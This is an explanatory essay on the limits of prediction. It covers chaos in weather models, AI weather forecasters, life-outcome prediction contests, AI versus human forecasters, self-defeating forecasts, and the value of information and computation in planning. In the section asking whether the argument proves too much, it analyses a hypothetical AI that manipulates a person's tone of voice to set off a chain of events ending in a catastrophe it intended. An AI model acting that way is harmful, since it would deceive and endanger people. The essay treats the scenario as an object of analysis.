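Lorenz (1975) gives a reason to class this as missing information. If observations cannot show which starting state is the true one, there is no basis for saying which later state will follow. He also warns that the theory doesn't establish how quickly predictability decays, and the length of the prediction horizon has always been less certain than the idea that one exists. The main objection to the 1969 model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model*, is that it uses an equation for two-dimensional flow. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability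 Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, not to Lorenz. Charney's group extrapolated it from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days.

Better models have given similar figures. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that reducing starting errors to a tenth of today's size would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other experiments, researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost identical states, and the runs became unrelated after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

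In the 2026 paper *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of air flow, from starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement errors. The differences grew first in rain clouds, and their energy increased about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. They then spread outwards and grew more slowly, doubling about once a day. Selz and Craig also ran coarser versions of ICON for longer, with starting differences that ranged from the full size of today's errors down to a thousandth of it. Towards the small end of that range, each further reduction extended the forecasts by less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, a figure that depends on how much error one is willing to tolerate.

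Today's forecasts have not reached this limit. Selz and Craig estimate that the rapid growth of tiny errors will start to dominate once starting errors shrink to about a tenth of their current size. Until then, better observations should keep extending forecasts at a steady rate. Durran and Gingrich (2014) came to a compatible view from simulations of two winter storms, in which the largest errors were on large scales from the start.

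Predicting the weather also takes far more computation than predicting pinball. ICON's grid points were 80 km apart in the coarsest version and 2.5 km apart in the finest. The finest version had 1,024 times as many columns of air and took 32 times as many time steps, so it needed roughly 33,000 times as much computation. Selz and Craig had enough computing power to run it for three simulated days, but not for the 45 they needed to measure the horizon. A forecaster with perfect observations would still need all of this computation.

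### Starting states chosen in hindsight

Since about 2022, AI models have made it possible to forecast the weather with much less computation. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather were trained on decades of data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. Because these models are neural networks, researchers can calculate how a small change to any input would alter the forecast.

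Vonich and Hakim used this to look for better starting states. They ran GraphCast, compared the forecast with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, run with more precise arithmetic, passed the usual test of usefulness for 27.5 days.

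The method uses the later weather to find the starting state, so it couldn't have produced those forecasts at the time. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find that state in advance. To overcome the information barrier, forecasters would need observations, available on the day, that pointed to the better starting state.

The adjustments might also have compensated for errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. If the adjustments had only made the states more accurate, Pangu-Weather would probably have improved more, although it could use only part of the adjusted data.

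In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested this directly. They left the starting state unchanged and fitted a small correction to the GraphCast model for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model caused the error.

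They then made both kinds of change at once, but kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. With this check, the new starting states alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31%, down from 79% without it, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14%. Much of the original gain was apparently specific to GraphCast. A more flexible version, with a separate correction to the model for each day, reduced the error by 87%, but the researchers think it more likely to have merely fitted the weather of those ten days. They are now unsure whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

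### Weather models without butterflies

Vonich and Hakim's original argument was somewhat persuasive. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to include individual storm clouds. If errors in those clouds ruin forecasts of large-scale weather within two weeks, it is surprising that any starting state lets such a model follow the real atmosphere for a month. Vonich and Hakim suggested that the small scales may affect the large ones only weakly.

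The AI models don't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. Selz and Craig ran six of them from the same slightly different starting states as ICON. Some, including Pangu-Weather, showed only the slow growth typical of large errors. If this were correct, forecasts could extend indefinitely as long as measurements kept improving. Others, including GraphCast, showed faster growth at first, but it came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rainfall. For two of the models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

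Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that a network can miss the butterfly effect because its training data are coarse-grained, leaving out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. They tested this on a simplified system of equations with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made good forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. An identical network trained on the full data showed something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

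They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that advance the forecast by 24 hours or by as little as one hour at a time. Forecasts from the 24-hour version were useful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version matched ICON's error growth much more closely, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Repeating a one-hour step many times may also cause the network's own errors to accumulate, so the simplified system is a better test of the trade-off.

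Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One remained accurate 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. In the real atmosphere, friction and mixing erase differences, and tiny errors grow enormously almost at once when the equations are reversed. A model that runs backwards so well has learned a smoother system than the real one. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, likewise found that models that stay stable over long runs tend to remove noise added to their inputs.

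This smoothness is useful for forecasting because the network learns the average effect of clouds on the weather without tracking each cloud, so it avoids the errors that come with tracking them. But a model in which small errors don't grow quickly is poor evidence that they don't grow quickly in the atmosphere. The case for a limit near two weeks also comes from models, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different starting state. But those models simulate the relevant physics, so roughly two weeks is still the best estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather can be predicted.

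### Predicting statistics instead of events

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can still use statistics. No one can say today whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next June, but past records give a good estimate of the probability. Similarly, for almost every starting number, the doubling rule spends half of its time below 0.5. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days.

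But even the statistics can be unpredictable in two kinds of chaos that Heninger and Johnson describe. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into different long-run patterns depending on how it starts. If a slight difference at the start decides whether a river floods one valley or another, records from the first valley are little help in predicting floods in the second. Some regularities may hold even then, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy is divided between large and small eddies.

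A model also has to reproduce the weather's long-term statistics. Lehmann and colleagues ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year, far beyond the point where the models could predict the weather on particular days. Some runs became numerically unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

### Quantum chance

The uncertainty principle sets a low limit on how many bounces a player can predict, but it is about 22 rather than the 12 that Heninger argues is fundamental. Heninger reasons that no one can fix the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom without making its velocity less certain. That trade-off would matter a great deal for a single electron, but a pinball is far heavier. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows a starting error of around 10^−17 metres, which takes about 22 bounces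 to grow to the size of a disc. Heat makes the atoms in the discs vibrate, so a real player would fail sooner.

After enough bounces, quantum theory gives only a probability for each place where the ball might turn up. On the usual interpretation, no earlier fact determines where the ball will be, but on some others such a fact exists and no measurement can reveal it in advance. Either way, the predictor is missing information that no instrument can supply, and neither a better theory of pinball nor a larger computer would replace it.

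### Chaos in brains

Heninger and Johnson are mainly interested in whether people are unpredictable for the same reason. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can each behave chaotically or non-chaotically. They treat the whole brain as an open question, because atomic-scale uncertainty might grow until it affects behaviour, or might die out at some intermediate scale where the details average away. They think chaos likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but find it only plausible that people's abilities depend on amplified atomic uncertainty.

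According to AI Impacts' companion page, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons, which is the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold, is typically less than a second. How long a copy of a brain would match the original also depends on how small the copy's initial errors are. Errors of one part in a billion would take about 21 Lyapunov times to grow to full size. Similarly, errors in weather forecasts double in about a day, yet forecasts are useful for more than a week because the errors start out small. The page concludes that even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within a second wherever the brain is chaotic, but this doesn't follow from the Lyapunov time alone.

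According to the page, however, the parts of the brain that matter for a given behaviour may not be chaotic, or the chaos may have stable statistics. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, because their brains are alike. Chaos is also hard to tell from noise in recordings of whole-brain activity, except in unusual cases such as epileptic seizures.

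The employee's password illustrates the first qualification. Someone who types the same ten characters every morning for a year behaves very predictably, whatever their individual neurons are doing. Chaos could have mattered on the day the employee chose the password, if a tiny difference in brain activity led to one word rather than another. In that case, even an excellent model of the employee's character would leave several passwords possible.

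### Does the argument prove too much?

Humans plan well enough to build bridges and land on the Moon. Critics cite this against the argument that chaos would keep a superintelligent AI from planning much better than we do. People who make that argument reason that planning requires prediction, and that the world is full of chaotic systems that nobody can predict. The critics reply that nothing in this reasoning is specific to AI, so it would equally show that humans cannot plan.

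A defender could answer that humans succeed by relying on the predictable parts of the world, and that we have already found most of them, leaving little for an AI to discover. But this is a much stronger claim than the existence of chaos, and it is hard to support. The defender would have to reconcile it with the progress that people still expect to make themselves, and rule out every way of avoiding chaotic systems or controlling them instead of predicting them.

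Playing pinball well doesn't require predicting the ball's path through many bounces. Heninger points out that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it safely, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that one therefore can't infer anything about the highest skill a player could reach from the unpredictability of an idealised table with no player. The commenter is right about the game as a whole, because the calculation limits only strategies that depend on where the ball will be after a dozen bounces between the discs.

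Weather forecasting gives some reason to think that regularities remain undiscovered. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day that closely resembled the present one, and neural networks use the records more effectively than that. Their success has been within the two-week horizon, however, and does not show that forecasting beyond it is possible.

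The reply works less well against the investigation's actual claims than against the argument that critics attack. Heninger and Johnson accept that AI could far surpass humans at many tasks. AI Impacts also doubts Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's proposal that humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence because intelligence matters less for long-term goals. In the investigation's account, chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence in some tasks but doesn't eliminate it.

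Chaos is a serious objection to plans that depend on exact prediction. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events that ends in the catastrophe the AI intended. If any link in such a chain depends on the details of a chaotic system, the AI would need measurements that it cannot get, however well it reasons. A plan that works for a wide range of outcomes, or that the AI can correct along the way, does not require exact prediction.

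## Finding which barrier binds in forecasts about people

Weather forecasters can use the equations of air flow to estimate how fast their errors will grow, but nobody has equations for a child's school grades or a couple's decision to have a baby. So researchers have to experiment with forecasts about people to find out why they fail. They can keep the data fixed and add computing power or improve the method, or they can keep the method fixed and add data. Adding data can mean recording more people or more facts about each person, and these can have opposite effects.

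### Separating the sources of error

Suppose a forecaster predicts children's grades on a scale from 1 to 4, knowing only whether each child's family owns its home. Suppose also that the children of homeowners average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The best prediction for each of them is 3.0, and its average squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. If the forecaster misjudges the average as 2.8, the error rises by 0.2² to 0.68. Even a perfect method using the same information would therefore reduce the error by only 6%.

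Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, write this split in general form. If X stands for the known facts, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

They call the first term on the right irreducible error. It comes from differences between people who look identical in the data, so no method can remove it using the same data, although asking those people another question might. The other term is learning error, which can come from a poor method or from too few examples. If grades rise with family income and then level off, a straight line will fit badly even with data on a million children. With data on only ten children, even the right kind of curve will probably be in the wrong place.

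Some error is irreducible because information about the person is missing, and some arises because there are too few examples to learn the general pattern. Unlimited computation would supply neither the information nor the examples, so only the error from a poor method could disappear without new data.

| Change | If the score improves | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Better method or more computing, same data | The old method missed something in the data | The data may contain nothing more, or all the methods may miss the same thing |
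| More people, same facts about each | There were too few examples | The facts may be exhausted, or the method may be too rigid to benefit |
| More facts, same people | The old facts were incomplete | The new facts may be irrelevant, or there may be too few people to learn how to use them |

An improvement on new cases proves that the earlier score was not the limit. A plateau is much weaker evidence that a limit exists. The language model that Finzi and colleagues trained on 48 steps of Rule 30 made no progress, even though a short program can predict every cell. A plateau is stronger evidence when many different methods reach the same score.

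### The Fragile Families Challenge

Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2020. Their Fragile Families Challenge used data from a study that had followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables covering each child's life up to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

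The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is zero for always guessing the average and one for perfect prediction. The best score for grades was 0.19. Compared with guessing the average, the squared error was 19% smaller, so the typical error was only 10% smaller. The best models were barely better than a simple regression on four variables that an expert chose.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used far more computation on the same survey. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single, automatically selected variable was 0.01.

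For 31% of the outcomes, the single-variable model did better than the model picked by the elaborate search. With data on only about 2,000 families, some of the many candidate models look good by luck, and more computing adds candidates without adding evidence about which is best.

High scores can also be less impressive than they look. The full search predicted the teenager's measured height with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the child's sex alone. But sex and height at age nine together also gave 0.62. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, describes a similar problem in forecasts of scientists' h-index, a measure of how often others cite their papers. The h-index is cumulative, so a forecast can look accurate because the future value includes the past one.

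Outcomes that combined several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict than others, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because random quirks in single answers partly cancel out when the answers are combined. Even so, most of the variation remained unexplained.

These results make it unlikely that a standard method could extract much more from this survey. They are weaker evidence about newer methods. For example, Cantrell and colleagues did not test models pretrained on many other tables of data, and they leave open how well such models would do.

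### What the survey missed

To find out what the data lacked, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many of them because the child's grades were far from what the Challenge's best model had predicted. To limit bias, the main interviewer did not know each child's predicted or actual grades.

Some of the causes they found arose after the last survey available to the model. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 and got 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term that counted he worked unsupervised in the basement, where he often played video games.

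Other causes were already present by age nine, but the survey had missed them or measured them crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because a neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better one. Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the most negative of four possible answers. That answer could not show that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

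Interviews with 40 families show that "irreducible" error need not be random. A forecaster who asked Bella's family again when she was 14 might have learned of her father's death. But convincing causes are easy to find once one knows what happened, and the interviews can't show how much of the total error such causes explain.

Adding every such detail to the survey would also give a model many more quantities to estimate. Even if an expert narrowed the variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on 2,121 children. More facts reduce irreducible error, but without more people they can increase learning error. The Challenge could not separate these effects because its organisers fixed both the number of families and the list of facts.

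### Predicting births in the Netherlands

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, varied the methods, the people and the facts. In a contest called PreFer, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some used a survey of about 1,400 people with known outcomes, and others used government registers covering about six million.

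The main score, F1, combines precision P (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall R (the share of people who had a child whom the model identified):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best survey model had 91% precision and 66% recall, for an F1 of 0.76. The best register model had 55% precision and 64% recall, for an F1 of 0.59.

Changing the method made little difference on the register data. The winning entry combined many decision trees, a well-established technique. A language model given life histories as text scored 0.57, and so did a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) trained on sequences of life events. Combining the best models didn't help. All five of the best models missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

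Training on more people helped at first. The best register model scored 0.50 when the researchers trained it on a sample as small as the survey's. Gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people, though up to four million were available. The survey score also seemed to level off, at around 1,000 people, but the researchers could test only up to 1,688, which is too few to show much.

The most useful addition was whether people intend to have a child, which the registers don't record. A simple model based only on the survey's question about this scored 0.64. Part of the survey's lead over the registers arose because more people in the survey sample had children, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Adjusting for this lowered the survey model's score to 0.63, just above the register model's 0.59. But the survey model also had the smaller squared error when both models predicted the same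 people. Missing facts therefore limited the register models more than a shortage of examples or computing power did.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much chance in conception and pregnancy limits prediction. In their simulation, the predictor knew each person's age, partnership and intentions exactly, but when people conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed were random. When the simulation matched the survey, the best possible model scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

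The real survey model scored 0.76, well below that, so this kind of chance doesn't explain all of its errors. But the simulated people never changed their minds, and couples who wanted a child started trying immediately. Real people are less consistent, which probably lowers the ceiling. Better medical or genetic data could raise it, because some of what the simulation treats as chance may have measurable causes.

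### Do tied forecasting contests show a ceiling?

In forecasting contests, people and machines can mostly use the same public evidence. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The score is logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more.

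Other contests also suggest rough equality. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for that benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

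The professionals and the bots may both have reached the limit of what can be predicted from public evidence. If a central bank's committee has not yet made up its mind, neither a professional nor a bot can look up its decision. The bots' progress relative to the professionals also slowed sharply between spring and summer 2026, as one would expect near such a limit.

But the summer result is too imprecise to show that the two teams were equal. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could really have been several points better. Two competitors who improve at different speeds will also be level at some moment, even if both are far from any limit.

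A better test is whether the two teams give the same probabilities. If both had the same evidence and had extracted everything from it, they would hold the same posterior for every question. Suppose they give probabilities p and q for an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error of their average is

((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)².

If the teams have equal scores but disagree, the average of their forecasts scores better than either team, so neither had reached the limit. Averaging helps in a similar way under a logarithmic score. Combining PreFer's register models brought no gain, so they passed a version of this test. A tie in average scores doesn't show whether the professionals and the bots would pass it.

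The bots seem not to have extracted everything from the public evidence. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer comparison, although far more bots than professionals took part. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If people do better with the same public evidence, the bots are limited by their method.

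Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity and argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. But if many forecasters copy the same prices, their scores will converge even when the prices are wrong. On the other side, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that language models continue to improve dramatically with more computation. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

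The tie between the bots and the professionals is more likely temporary than the result of a shared information limit, at least for questions that reward careful research. A shared limit would become the better explanation if bots with much more computing power and better methods kept tying with the professionals for several years, and averaging the two groups' forecasts did not improve accuracy.

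### Forecasts that change the outcome

The forecasts in the Fragile Families Challenge and PreFer could not affect the outcomes, which had already happened. But when people act on a forecast, they can make it false. If a school had given Bella extra help because a model predicted failing grades, she might have passed. A better model could then get a worse score, which would mislead anyone using that score to diagnose what limits the model.

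Suppose titotal's program has to announce its guess to the employee, who changes the password if the guess is right and keeps it otherwise. The announced guess can't match the password the employee ends up with, even if the program knows the current password and exactly how the employee will react. The program could still predict that password correctly if it sealed its prediction in an envelope, where the employee couldn't see it.

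Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In 1965, Michael Scriven argued that a contrarian doesn't need to hear the prediction, because one with the same data and reasoning ability as the predictor can work it out and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that this assumes both have time to finish their calculations, although each calculation has to take account of the other. Scriven's version therefore depends partly on how long each calculation takes, unlike the case in which the employee hears the guess.

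Some public forecasts can allow for their own influence. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954, as did Herbert Simon for elections. Let f(x) be the share of the vote that a candidate gets after a pollster publishes a forecast of x. The forecast comes true if f(x) = x. Since a vote share must lie between 0 and 1, f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal 0 somewhere in that range, so at least one forecast would come true if published.

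For example, suppose some voters back the underdog, and f(x) = 0.7 − 0.2x. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 58%, but if the pollster announces 58.3%, the candidate gets 58.3%.

The argument requires f to be continuous. This is roughly true for a large electorate, where a slightly different forecast changes few votes, but a single contrarian may switch abruptly. If the employee keeps the password whenever the announced chance of keeping it is below 50%, and changes it otherwise, even a probabilistic forecast can't match what happens.

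The pollster also can't learn f from the proof, and finding it requires information about how voters react. More than one forecast may work, too. An announcement that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it, while an announcement that it is safe can keep customers calm. Either forecast would come true if announced, so the forecaster partly chooses the outcome.

### Wolpert's theorem

The physicist David Wolpert proves a related limit in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*. No computer inside the universe can correctly predict everything in advance, even if one counts only the questions that someone could pose to it. The proof assumes that the universe could contain a second computer of the same power.

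A simplified version uses two computers, A and B, that each answer yes or no. A has to predict whether B will answer yes, and B has to predict whether A will answer no. A is right only if the two answers are the same, and B is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong no matter how they compute their answers.

The theorem does not rely on chaos or quantum effects, and it holds even if the computer is infinitely fast or has the correct answer as part of its input. Neither more information nor more computation can remove the limit. As with the contrarian employee, the answer the predictor has to give is tied to the fact it has to predict in a way that prevents the two from matching.

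One unavoidable mistake is enough to prove the theorem, so we can't infer from it how often a predictor will be wrong on ordinary questions. The theorem doesn't prevent an astronomer from predicting every eclipse in the next century, or titotal's program from guessing a password that the employee has no chance to change.

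## Planning when exact prediction is out of reach

Planners can often do well without an exact prediction. Suppose a couple is planning a garden wedding six months ahead, far beyond the two-week limit of weather forecasts. Past records give a 30% chance of rain that afternoon. Rain would cost them 10,000, and hiring a hall instead would cost 4,000. If they have to commit now, the garden is the better choice because its expected cost is 3,000.

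The couple could hedge by hiring a marquee for 2,000, which would keep everyone dry in any weather. Or, if the hall will hold the date for a fee of 500, they could delay the decision until the day before, when we can treat the forecast as certain, and pay the 4,000 only if it is going to rain. Their expected cost would then be 500 + 0.3 × 4,000 = 1,700.

The couple lacked a fact, so a faster computer would not have helped them. A planner who has the facts but can't finish the calculation needs other remedies.

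| What the planner lacks | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Asking, measuring, experimenting, hedging, keeping options open | Longer calculation from the same evidence |
| Computation | Approximation, better algorithms, reusing earlier results, stopping early | More evidence, unless it shortens the calculation |

All of these remedies cost something, so the planner also has to decide how much each is worth.

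### The value of information

The value of information is how much better a planner can expect a decision to turn out if they learn a given fact first. Let a stand for the available actions, U for the payoff and y for what the planner might learn. The value is

E[max E(U | a, y)] − max E(U | a),

where each "max" picks the best action. The first term is the average payoff for a planner who sees y before choosing, and the second is the payoff for one who has to choose without it.

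*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints the 1966 paper in which Ronald Howard set out this theory. Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2 (in millions of dollars, say). The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000.

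Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one or both of the unknown numbers.

| What the company learns | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $281,000 | – |
| Its own cost | $292,000 | $10,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | $563,000 | $281,000 |
| Both | $583,000 | $302,000 |

The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then bid just below its rival, or stay out if the rival's bid is too low to undercut profitably. Real experts are less reliable than a clairvoyant, so the company should pay them no more than the clairvoyant's information would be worth. It should spend no more than about $10,000 on accountants to estimate its own cost.

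The same calculation works for the password. In the invented case from earlier, the password had a 60% chance of following one of 50 equally likely patterns and was otherwise random. Suppose a correct first guess wins 1,000. The best guess succeeds 1.2% of the time, so it is worth 12. A clue that cuts the 50 patterns to five, without changing the 60%, raises the chance to 12% and the expected winnings to 120, so the program should pay up to 108 for it. Learning the password itself would add 988, so no clue can be worth more than that.

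Suppose the program could learn only whether the password is random. This would give it almost a full bit of information but wouldn't help it, because it would make the same guess either way. Its chance of being right would rise to 2% if there was a pattern and fall to practically zero if there wasn't, so its average chance would stay at 1.2%.

The clue would gain some value if the program lost 15 for a wrong guess and could decline to guess. Without the clue, the program would expect to lose about 3 by guessing, so it would decline. With the clue, it would guess only when there was a pattern, which would happen 60% of the time. It would expect to win about 5 each time it guessed, so the clue would be worth about 3. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives the conditions under which the most informative step is also the one that most improves the decision.

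### The value of computation

A calculation can improve a decision just as a new fact can. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the result of a calculation as "internal" information, which comes from thinking rather than the outside world. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, a 1989 paper with a medical application, defined an expected value of computation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory in 1991.

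*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the planner performs it and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the planner should stop computing and act. In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, Liu (1999) writes that computing is pointless when it can't change the choice or when the delay would lose more than the computing gains.

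In the password example, more computing wouldn't help the program because it already has the exact probabilities. But if it also had the hash of the password, it could hash the 50 patterns in a fraction of a second and would find the password 60% of the time, raising the expected winnings from 12 to about 600. The clue that was worth 108 would then be worth almost nothing, because it would save the program only 45 hashes.

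If none of the 50 patterns matched, the program would have to decide whether to search through the random passwords. At 10^10 tries a second, a month of searching has about a 3% chance of success, so it is worth about 31. With the slow hash, which allows 10^4 tries a second, a month is worth 0.00003. The program should search only if the month of computing costs less than the search is worth.

A planner who faces many similar tasks can also do work in advance to reduce the work each task takes. If a table takes 1,000 hours to build and saves two hours each time someone uses it, the planner recovers the time spent building it after 500 uses. Sunehag gives the example of a neural network trained on the values a chess engine's search assigned to moves. The network can play strongly without searching, because the engine did the searching beforehand, but someone still has to train the network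 and store the result.

### Choosing what to find out

If a planner can do only some of the possible tests and calculations, choosing which ones to do is also a planning problem. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, illustrate this with a robot that can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1, because it saves the cost of digging, and digging and finding nothing is worth 0.

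| Site | Value of a find | Chance of a find | Time for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Silver | 3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Copper | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average. If it has five units of time for tests, it should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver and testing for it would be useless. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This plan raises the expected payoff to about 2.28.

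With three sites, the robot can compare every possible plan. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that with many sites, choosing even the first test is NP-hard, although each site needs at most one test and each test has only two possible results.

Another example is a newspaper company that has a few hours each night to improve the delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it saves the most by spending three on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city, where the computer makes no useful progress until late in the calculation. Dividing the time optimally is NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check), even if the company can predict exactly what each hour will save. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the one before, because the company can then give each hour to the city where it saves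 the most.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* says that choosing computations optimally is intractable, but that some thought about what to compute can be better than none. A common shortcut is to estimate the value of one step at a time, which can fail when steps are useful only in combination. Suppose a prize is behind the left door if two hidden coins match and behind the right door if they differ. Seeing both coins reveals where the prize is, but seeing only one leaves the chances at 50:50, so a planner who looks only one step ahead would see no benefit in checking either coin.

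### Why missing information makes plans harder to compute

Missing facts also make planning take more computation. If a planner sees the full state of the world before every action, it can work backwards. It finds the best last action for each possible state, then uses those results to find the best second-to-last action, and so on. With K states, K actions and K steps, this takes about K^4 operations (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*), or 160,000 if K is 20.

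When the planner sees only an imperfect signal of the state, as a doctor sees symptoms but not the disease, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The best action may then depend on everything the planner has done and seen so far. With 20 possible actions and 20 possible signals at each step, there are 400^20, or about 10^52, possible histories of 20 steps.

The planner can summarise each history as a probability for every state, because the past affects the future only through the current state. But there are infinitely many possible sets of probabilities, and the number needed to approximate them all closely grows exponentially with the number of states.

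In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that a cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this difficulty completely. They proved that planning with partial observations is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) added cases in which the planner sometimes sees the true state, in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*.

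| What the planner sees | Difficulty of finding the best plan for a limited number of steps |
|---|---|
| The full state at every step | Polynomial time |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| The full state at random steps, otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
| Partial clues | PSPACE-complete |
| Partial clues, and the full state at random steps | Still PSPACE-hard |

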